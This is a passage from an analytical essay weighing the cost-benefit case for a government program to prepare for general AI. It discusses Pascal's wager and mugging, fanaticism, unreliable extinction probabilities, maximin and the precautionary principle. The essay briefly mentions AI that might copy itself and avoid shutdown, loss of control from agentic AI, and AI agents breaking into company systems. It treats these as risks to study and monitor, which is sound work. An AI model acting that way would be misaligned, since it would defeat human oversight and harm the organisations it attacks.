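The die seems an imperfect comparison, however, because its odds stay fixed, while the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from about 2070 to 2033 in roughly six years. The Wright and Fermi examples are also hand-picked, since people tend to forget the inventors who said "fifty years" and were right. And people did respond to warning signs in 2023. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in Rosenberg and colleagues' project did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

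Yudkowsky has a stronger case about agreement. He predicted that experts would go on disagreeing until almost the end, and so far they have. The Turing test was once supposed to settle the matter, but AI has passed it and experts still disagree. He concludes that anyone who waits for general agreement will, even in the best case, act too late to help much, a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes. Another reader, more hopeful, suggested that governments could choose a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practice responding to it, since people leave the building when the alarm rings partly because schools drilled them to do it.

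### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a milder version of the same problem in the evidence dilemma described earlier. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. By the time researchers have studied one system thoroughly, companies may be selling a more capable one.

Pindyck's two irreversibilities also apply to acting too early and acting too late on AI, with a bad law in place of the filters. Acting too early can leave a bad law in force for decades, but a later government can repeal it, while acting too late could lead to extinction, which is permanent. The two mistakes therefore deserve different standards of proof, though not every early law is a good idea, because a government that passes many of them also bears the burden of the useless ones.

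Some kinds of preparation, such as testing and monitoring, also ease the dilemma because they produce the evidence that policymakers lack. A government that waited for proof before monitoring would be delaying the search for that proof. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds weak plausibility, not proof of danger, but concludes that this is enough to justify continued monitoring as AI systems become more autonomous.

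Full proof may never come, and the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study didn't ask for it. Theoretical arguments didn't persuade most of them, but they said demonstrations would shift their views. One of the best cruxes the two groups found, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk, was whether METR or a similar organization would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. At least half of the skeptics had some question that was about as informative to them as one where a bad answer would raise an estimate of existential catastrophe from 1% to 3.4%. After such an answer, they would still think that AI will very probably not destroy humanity by 2100. But 3.4% by 2100 is more than 0.4% per decade, which is enough to justify the $10 billion program even if the program removes only a thousandth of the risk.

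## Whether the argument is a version of Pascal's wager

Justifying a $10 billion program with a probability of a fraction of a percent may seem too easy. These calculations depend mostly on the size of the loss, so anyone who wants a stronger result can count more lives. In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar arithmetic to argue that people should live as if God exists. Philosophers have criticized his argument ever since, and some critics think the case for preparing for general AI has the same flaws.

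### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists. But everyone has to live one way or the other, so he asked which way was the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out his best-known argument as a table much like the one for preparing:

| | God exists | God doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite happiness | Something finite |
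| Wager against God | Something finite | Something finite |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering for God is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (something finite) = ∞.

The expected value of wagering against God is finite. So everyone should wager for God unless p, the probability that God exists, is exactly zero, and it makes no difference whether p is a half or one in a trillion. Pascal knew that people can't believe at will, so he told them to act like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

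The break-even probability for preparing was C / (q × e × L). If L is infinite, this probability is zero, so any chance of success justifies any finite cost. If L is finite, a skeptic can reject the conclusion by showing that p, q or e is low enough, or C high enough.

Pascal also had a simpler argument, that someone who wagers for God and is wrong loses nothing. He immediately imagined an opponent who replied, "I may perhaps wager too much." The opponent is right, since a life of religious duties requires sacrifices. Anyone who says that we lose nothing by preparing for general AI makes the same mistake as Pascal.

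The most famous objection to the wager is that there are too many gods. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later added the gods of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile pointed out that for every real number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If all these gods offer infinite rewards, the wager supports each of them equally.

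Defenders of Pascal reply that some gods are more probable than others, and that people should bet on the most probable one. That is reasonable, but much of the wager's appeal was that it didn't require good estimates of these probabilities.

Pascal's wager also gives no reason to choose one action over another. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads still has an infinite expected value, because half of infinity is infinity. So does someone who ignores the question, as long as there is some chance that they will end up believing anyway.

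People have used the same reasoning about technology. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticized an argument for banning all research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. He attributed the argument to Mazzocchi, who held that a ban was justified if there was "even the smallest possibility" of creating a bacterium against which people were helpless. Anyone who would ban research on general AI on the same grounds is making Pascal's argument.

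### A mugging without infinity

Infinity causes serious problems for Pascal's wager, but Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells a story in which removing it doesn't solve them.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. He promises to bring back double that amount the next day, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. Pascal sensibly replies that the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

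The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, which let him deliver any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return:

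(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days.

Pascal always maximizes expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

His mistake, if he made one, was to name a probability for any promise at all before he heard how big it was. When the mugger was only offering money, Pascal let the probability fall as the promise grew, and that protected him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, would give Bostrom's mugger less than one chance in a quintillion, which is low enough to keep the wallet. (Yudkowsky was worried about far larger numbers, which can grow much faster than any ordinary penalty for implausibility.)

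### Etzioni's charge and Balfour's pint

Oren Etzioni raised Pascal's wager in the debate about AI in the 2020 article that proposed the canaries. He wrote that theorists such as Bostrom want people to plan for very unlikely disasters "as though they were inevitable," on the grounds that the consequences are so profound that the odds don't matter. Etzioni called this silly because "it can be used to justify just about anything." He added his own version of the perverse master, an anti-Christian God who promises everlasting hell for every Christian act.

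If anybody reasons like that, Etzioni is right. But Bostrom probably doesn't, and *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about the article, suggests that Etzioni misread him. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. The odds matter in that calculation, because halving the reduction would halve its value. But he gets this result only by counting an enormous number of people who don't exist yet, so it is easy to see why Etzioni thought of Pascal.

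The philosopher Dylan Balfour bases a mugging on this kind of calculation in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A descendant of Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger asks him for a pint. The stranger first gets him to agree that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion lives. He then says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the only vaccine that would work.

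Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance if it is. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days at the stranger's figure of 20,000 days per life. The stranger mistakenly says 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint.

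The stranger then warns him that he will face the same kind of argument for the rest of his life, because every choice carries some tiny risk to humanity's future. If he drives to one shop rather than another, for example, he is slightly more likely to crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, these tiny risks outweigh everything else.

Balfour's mugging is harder to dismiss than Bostrom's because it doesn't rely on magic. Putting ten quadrillion lives, valued at $10 million each, into the earlier example lowers the break-even chance of general AI from 0.06% to about 1 in 50 billion. Almost no skeptic would put the chance low enough to justify refusing.

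Counting only people who are already alive doesn't weaken the stranger's argument much. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 8 billion people is worth $80, which is far more than a pint costs. The weak point in the argument is the probability, which Pascal made up on the spot.

### Ordinary risks

Kokotajlo wrote in his reply to Etzioni that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon may be small, but is much higher than the chance of a car accident today or a house fire. He argued that if preparing for AI is a Pascal's wager, then so are wearing a seat belt and buying insurance.

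*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blog essay, makes the same point with higher numbers. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody argued that the chance was one in a sextillion but still mattered because the future was so big. The author's own guess was "maybe 1%," which is about the share of people who have red hair. Most new technologies, such as malaria vaccines, do have a Pascalian chance of killing everyone, so people don't ask their inventors about that risk.

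Yudkowsky now regrets the name "Pascal's mugging." He complains that people use it whenever an appeal to high stakes makes them feel mugged, whether or not the probability is low. He thinks Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that large stakes alone don't make an argument Pascalian. He also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs to justify work on existential risk, because he thinks there are much better chances of reducing the risk.

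People also take precautions against risks far below 1%. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash on any given flight is below one in a million. Airliners still have at least two engines, and pilots practice losing one just after takeoff. Astronomers track asteroids, although the chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Some of these precautions may cost more than they are worth, but nobody considers the pilots' training an example of Pascal's mugging. One in a million therefore seems a cautious threshold above which risks deserve an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Some risks below it may deserve one too, particularly where good data support the estimate, as with asteroids.

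*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 essay, points out a weakness in the comparison with seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a seat belt to reduce it seems sensible. But wearing one requires almost no sacrifice, so it doesn't follow that somebody should give up a great deal for one chance in a million. This objection has little force against the $10 billion program, which costs each American only $29, but it does apply to a long pause in AI development, which might require giving up a great deal.

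Anyone who replies that the risks are ordinary must also give up the claim that the stakes are too high for the odds to need arguing about. One person in the earlier discussion put the chance of human extinction over the next decade at 1 in 10 million. If that figure is right and the program removes a tenth of the risk, its benefit to Americans is worth about $34 million, and spending $10 billion on it would be foolish.

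### The chance of making a difference

An argument for acting against a likely catastrophe can still be Pascalian, because that depends on the chance that the act prevents the catastrophe. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to push it away by magic in exchange for a wallet. The danger is real, but the offer is still a Pascal's mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't do anything about the asteroid. For a program of preparation, the chance of preventing the catastrophe is p × q × e, but the high numbers people quote in these arguments are usually estimates of p × q.

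Someone who works in AI safety made much the same point after reading *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, writing that even if the risk isn't vanishingly small, a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

Two extreme cases show the difference. A government program that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, and nobody would call that Pascal's mugging. A donor who gives $10,000 and lowers the chance by one in 100 million saves an expected 80 people. That is $125 a life, compared with roughly $4,000 for bed nets that protect people from malaria. But $10,000 worth of bed nets would probably save two or three people, while the donation has a 99.999999% chance of saving nobody.

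Someone who works on the problem directly may have much better odds of making the difference than a donor. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century, and a team of five researchers adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that it is safe. The team then has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. That is an ordinary probability, though it depends on the 0.3-point figure, which is a guess.

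For government policy, the relevant chance is the government's chance of reducing the risk. It is much more plausible that a state could reduce a large risk than that a particular citizen could, but someone still has to show that a state can. If Marcus is right that the safety work so far has not solved the core problem, e may be very small even for a state, and a high p won't make up for that.

### Judging small contributions together

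If their contributions add up, a million donors who each lower the risk by one in 100 million would together lower it by one percentage point, as much as the government program does. If they all refuse because one in 100 million is too small to bother with, the expected number of lives lost is 80 million higher.

The same thing happens with seat belts. If driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, driving one mile carries a risk of one in 500 million. A driver who considers each mile separately and ignores any risk below one in a million will never wear a seat belt, even though the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* concludes that people should judge repeated or collective acts together. A $10 donation might then count as part of humanity's effort to reduce the risk, even though its effect alone would be negligible.

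However, it is hard to say who belongs in the group. One reader objected that people can influence their own future driving, but have hardly any influence over what the rest of humanity does about existential risk. The reader also asked whether the group should include the people who are creating the danger. The essay's author tentatively suggested everyone who takes the same action, but admitted that this was still too vague.

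Another reader raised a harder case. Everyone on Earth has to choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of something horribly painful, and everyone ignores chances that small. All 8 billion people take the chance, and about 8,000 suffer horribly. They all agree that this is worse than 8 billion trivial inconveniences, yet none of them made a mistake by their own rule. The author was willing to say that the 8,000 were unlucky, but thought that people should add the risks up if each could accept the inconvenience to spare somebody else the risk. It seems odd that a risk should count for more because it falls on another person.

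Someone who uses expected value doesn't face this puzzle, because a millionth of a large benefit is worth a millionth as much, whoever else contributes. Only people who ignore small probabilities have to decide how to group them. For a government program the grouping is fairly natural, because the government decides on the whole $10 billion.

The mugger's chance of being honest is so small that adding up a million like it still leaves a negligible chance. If a million muggers made Pascal the same offer, each with one chance in 10 quadrillion of being honest, the chance that any of them was honest would be at most one in 10 billion. It would probably be much lower, because if the Seventh Dimension doesn't exist, they are all lying. The million donors' chances are linked too, since they will all fail if safety research doesn't work, and the one percentage point has to reflect that possibility.

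### What decision theory offers

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it requires giving up any certain good for any chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently larger one. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* gives the example of a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating vast numbers of blissful lives. If the possible number of lives is large enough, funding the research has the higher expected value.

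This is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. He then keeps offering new tickets, each for ten times as many years and with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working. Each trade seems good, because the years increase greatly and the odds barely change. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than a one in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies soon afterwards.

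Anyone who wants to avoid this must either refuse one of the trades, although each looks excellent, or hold that every trade is an improvement and yet the last ticket is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that require accepting every trade "reckless" and theories that require refusing one "timid," and they find both unattractive. Reckless theories rank even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, which brings back Pascal's wager and its problem of many possible gods.

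The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. As outcomes approach the limit, further improvements count for almost nothing, so the devil's later offers stop being tempting. But suppose that 10 billion years of happy life is very close to the limit, and that a fair coin decides between these results:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^10 happy years | One hour of misery |
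| Option B | 10^80 happy years | Two hours of misery |

A theory with such a limit prefers A, because it treats the extra happy years as worth less than an hour of misery. That seems wrong. A limit can also, oddly, make the value of helping people depend on faraway events. If enough good things have happened in other galaxies to bring the universe close to the limit, rescuing a billion people from poverty has only trivial value.

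Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should keep large values but treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Otherwise, he says, maximizing expected utility can leave them needlessly poor and close to death. Nicolaus Bernoulli had the same idea in the early 18th century. It fits how most people think and immediately resolves both mugger cases.

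The main difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that people can divide any outcome into less probable ones. Suppose general AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years. There are over 300 million seconds in ten years, so the chance of a catastrophe beginning in any particular second is about one in 30 billion. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million could ignore the risk in each second, and so ignore the whole catastrophe. To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, where the total probability is below the threshold. But this version has the unappealing implication that helping 10^80 people with a probability just below the threshold is no better than helping one person with a probability just above it.

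*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to soften that threshold by giving probabilities less and less weight as they approach it. It also combines outcomes of similar value before deciding whether to ignore them. These changes help, but the author admits that the method can't handle a choice with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as valuable as the one before. This limitation is acceptable, since expected value doesn't give a very sensible answer in that case either.

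The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks that all the ways of avoiding fanaticism are worse than fanaticism itself. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide. Their choices will depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. In some cases they will even reject a ranking of options that they know they would accept if they learned more. Other philosophers have attacked the argument about Egypt, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

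He may be right that every rule has some strange results. But a skeptic can reject fanaticism for a more practical reason. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is sometimes too coarse to support a very small probability, so rounding it down to zero can be reasonable. Nobody has evidence that could show whether the probability for the brewery's electricity bill is one in a quadrillion or one in a quintillion, but the expected value of the pint differs a thousandfold between the two.

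A government can decide whether to prepare without settling this debate. The table shows whether each rule lets a given chance justify a small cost, with one in a million as the threshold for ignoring a probability.

| Rule | Program that cuts the risk by 1 in 100 | Donor who cuts it by 1 in 100 million | Balfour's pint, 1 in a quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no limit on value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
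| Expected value with a limit | Yes | Yes | Only if the limit is high |
| Ignore tiny chances, one act at a time | Yes | No | No |
| Ignore tiny chances, similar acts together | Yes | Yes, if enough others give | No |

The rules disagree about the donor and the pint, but they all support the program.

### Many muggers

Someone who maximizes expected value may also be able to refuse the mugger without ignoring remote possibilities. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's story with a stranger who points out that one of the mugger's friends might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. That is extremely unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The two possibilities cancel, leaving the ordinary value of the wallet. The mugger's trick was to mention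 one remote possibility and leave out equally remote ones that favor keeping the wallet.

They also argue that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim to enormous powers, since a being who had them would have little need for Pascal's wallet.

This is the many-gods objection again, but it doesn't justify ignoring every small chance. When Pascal drives, the greenhouse gases from his car have a tiny chance of making the world worse and a tiny chance of making it better. Worse is more likely, so he should take the difference into account. Likewise, if he fears that the mugger will knock him out, he should step back. The chance of a blow at any particular instant is tiny, but being farther away lowers it at every instant.

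Balfour's Pascal tries the same defense by inventing a story in which the shop near the diplomats is safer, because its calm blue packaging makes future politicians less likely to act rashly. The stranger replies that two absurd stories are unlikely to have exactly the same probability, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference would settle the choice. Hiller and Hasan accept that their answer works against Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical, but they think at least some of his are. That seems right for the shops, where nobody has any evidence about which story is more likely.

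Preparing for general AI can also backfire, as when a weak test gives false confidence. But there is reason to expect more good than harm, because testing sometimes finds faults that engineers can then fix. If preparation were exactly as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, the two chances would cancel and it would be worthless. A program with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing one would still lower the risk by 1 in 2,000.

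The argument from symmetry is stronger against some specific measures. Many people who work on AI safety believe that some respected projects in their field increase the danger, and they disagree about which ones. The argument is stronger still against the efforts of a private citizen who hopes to influence someone who knows someone at an AI company. Those efforts might lower the risk by one in 100 million, but they might just as easily raise it, and the citizen will probably never find out which. The smaller the chance of making a difference, the less evidence there usually is that the difference will be good.

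### Which versions are Pascalian

The $10 billion program is worth its cost to Americans if p × q × e is greater than C / L, which is about 3 in a million when L is $3.4 quadrillion. If L counts only Americans alive today, the program can't pass this test on Pascalian odds, because the test requires a larger chance of preventing harm than many ordinary safety measures offer. A skeptic who puts p and q at 5% each, and thinks the program removes a hundredth of the risk, expects it to lower the chance of catastrophe by 25 in a million. That reduction is small, but it is in the same class as those from ordinary precautions such as seat belts and spare engines.

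Counting everyone alive lowers the required chance to about 1 in 8 million, which brings the argument close to Pascal's wager. Counting ten quadrillion future people lowers it so far that almost any scenario would meet it, which makes the argument Pascalian. Saying that the stakes make the odds irrelevant is also Pascalian, as is demanding an enormous sacrifice, such as a permanent ban on AI, for a one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding extinction.

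Small grants are a harder case because a $1 million grant passes the same test even if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 3.4 billion, which sounds like Pascal's mugging. The government can reasonably judge such a grant as part of the whole $10 billion program if it is one of the 10,000 grants that make up the program. But a skeptic has good reason to turn down a grant that is unlikely to succeed and isn't part of a larger effort.

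## What to do if no probability can be trusted

The 5% for q in the worked example was only an illustration, and a skeptic may object that nobody could give a much better estimate. If the chance of catastrophe is unknowable, nobody can say whether it is above or below the break-even point.

### Where a probability could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think people should also ask for evidence when someone forecasts extinction, and that forecasters have no good answer.

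Most estimates of risk come from counting similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". No class is perfect, but choosing a different one for car accidents might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have used extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. Deaths caused by today's AI don't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

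A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them, because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency. AI agents have now broken into several companies' systems, so there are small failures to count, but nobody knows how these relate to the chance of a large one.

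Without cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Even so, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters put it between roughly zero and 1%. Pinker argued in 2018 that because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, such a probability is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence." He thought such estimates tended to be too high, partly because vivid disasters come easily to mind and partly because audiences mistake gloom for seriousness.

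Forecasters might defend a guess by pointing to their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%. The better forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of outscoring the other under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

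That overstates the difficulty. The two forecasters agree on nearly all of those questions, and luck hides the difference between them on the rest. About a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart if both answered the same ones, all about events with less than a 1% chance. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 one-in-a-million events expects three of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. But a good record on rare storms and coups wouldn't show that a forecaster understands AI, so the lack of a reference class is still a problem.

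The argument is much stronger against estimates of q than against estimates of p. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI's progress, because forecasters can build a relevant track record, and they object mainly to loose definitions. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question was really about graduate exams.

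One reader of the essay raised another difficulty with q. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but AI companies do some safety work anyway, so it is unclear what "nobody has prepared" would mean. It is probably best to count only the risk that remains after that work, though this doesn't make q easier to measure.

### Whether declining to act is also an estimate

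Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, since calling a danger "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asked by how much. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their blog, AI Snake Oil, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

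These are good replies, and the first can be quantified. A government that weighs expected costs and benefits should reject the $10 billion program only if p × q × e is below about 3 in a million. If p is 5% and the program removes a tenth of the risk, q has to be below 0.06%. It would be surprising for someone who says that nobody knows the probabilities to hold such a precise belief.

A government that declines to prepare for general AI doesn't necessarily believe its arrival is unlikely, because it may have other reasons. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses his two Labradors to show that a choice can imply a probability even when there are no good grounds for one. Their reactions to cars and strange noises imply probabilities too. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could,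 if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the limits has to justify the probabilities behind them. This political principle doesn't depend on the risk being low. It is a strong objection to a ban on publishing open AI models, but a weak one to a research grant, which limits nobody's freedom except through taxes. Though they are two of the most thorough critics of the probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor support a good deal of preparation. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) includes research on AI risks and early warning systems among its "no regret" policies.

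Hickman also thinks that rough numbers are useful because people can watch them change. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and forecasters have many more past invasions than extinctions to go on. Bengio trusts surveys of AI researchers to some extent, as he would trust economists' long-term predictions. He says the surveys are an important signal but can't be the sole basis for policy.

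### Choosing by the worst case

If the critics are right about q, the expected-value argument can't be made. A different argument might still work, because some decision rules don't use probabilities.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people know what might happen but can't say how likely it is. The best-known rule for this situation is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave an example in 2006. Option A leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would be wise to take B.

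Maximin is a poor rule for general use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the case of one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Under maximin the first option wins, so people give up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore recommended the rule only under four conditions, building on the work of the philosopher John Rawls:

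- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- People care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has to say that we lack reliable probabilities for AI, at least for q. This is awkward for skeptics, because without probabilities they lose their best defense against a rule based only on the worst case. Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare, though, and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

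The most doubtful condition is that there is little to gain. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Bengio himself thinks humanity could benefit immensely if people learned to control AI and to share control of it peacefully. Gardiner argued that climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. One could say the same of a $10 billion program, but hardly of giving up general AI. Some philosophers take the condition to mean that no gain could outweigh certain losses, in which case the size of AI's benefits doesn't matter. But people don't seem to think of their own deaths that way, since they accept a small risk of dying for minor gains, such as when they cross a busy road to buy ice cream.

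Extinction is clearly an unacceptable result, but the cautious option also has to guarantee a minimum that people can accept. Preparing for general AI can't guarantee that, because it may fail.

The requirement that a threat be realistic rules out Bostrom's mugger. It probably lets in loss of control over AI, for which the October 2026 review found "weak plausibility," but somebody has to decide how plausible a threat must be. That decision is very close to an estimate of probability, so the rule doesn't entirely avoid relying on probabilities. It is also easy to get wrong. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and Sunstein says that example now looks badly out of date.

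### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Gardiner meant his conditions as one of many versions of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and for the activity's supporters to bear the burden of proof. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) also places the burden of proof on supporters, but only in extreme cases, where the harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin.

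The Rio version supports preparing for general AI if preparing is cost-effective, which again depends on e and C. The version Taleb and colleagues propose would require companies to show that general AI is safe before building it. Nobody can do that yet, so development would pause. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists haven't settled whether AI threatens humanity's existence, international law could in theory require precautionary regulation.

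Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precaution. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. But expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people die younger. By one estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the stricter limit might kill nearly 30 people a year. (By the highest estimate he cites, $50 million, it would kill four.) Sunstein doesn't vouch for any of these figures. He argues that a principle against risking lives would forbid both leaving the arsenic in the water and tightening the limit.

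A strong precautionary principle would likewise rule out both building general AI, which might end in catastrophe, and stopping it, which might leave people to die of diseases it would have cured.

Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Regulators who waited for proof that asbestos was linked to lung disease acted too late. This answer works well when the choice is between possible extinction and spending $29 a person, but less well for a pause in AI development, because someone can always say that general AI would have prevented some other catastrophe.

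In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. He has also suggested a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. In his 2024 paper, he asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he adds, "well, so be it." That attitude is sensible for a cheap program, but too casual for a measure that might delay new medicines by a decade.

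### An example with three rankings

Another rule that needs no probabilities is minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse its result is than the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Unlike maximin, it gives some weight to missed benefits.

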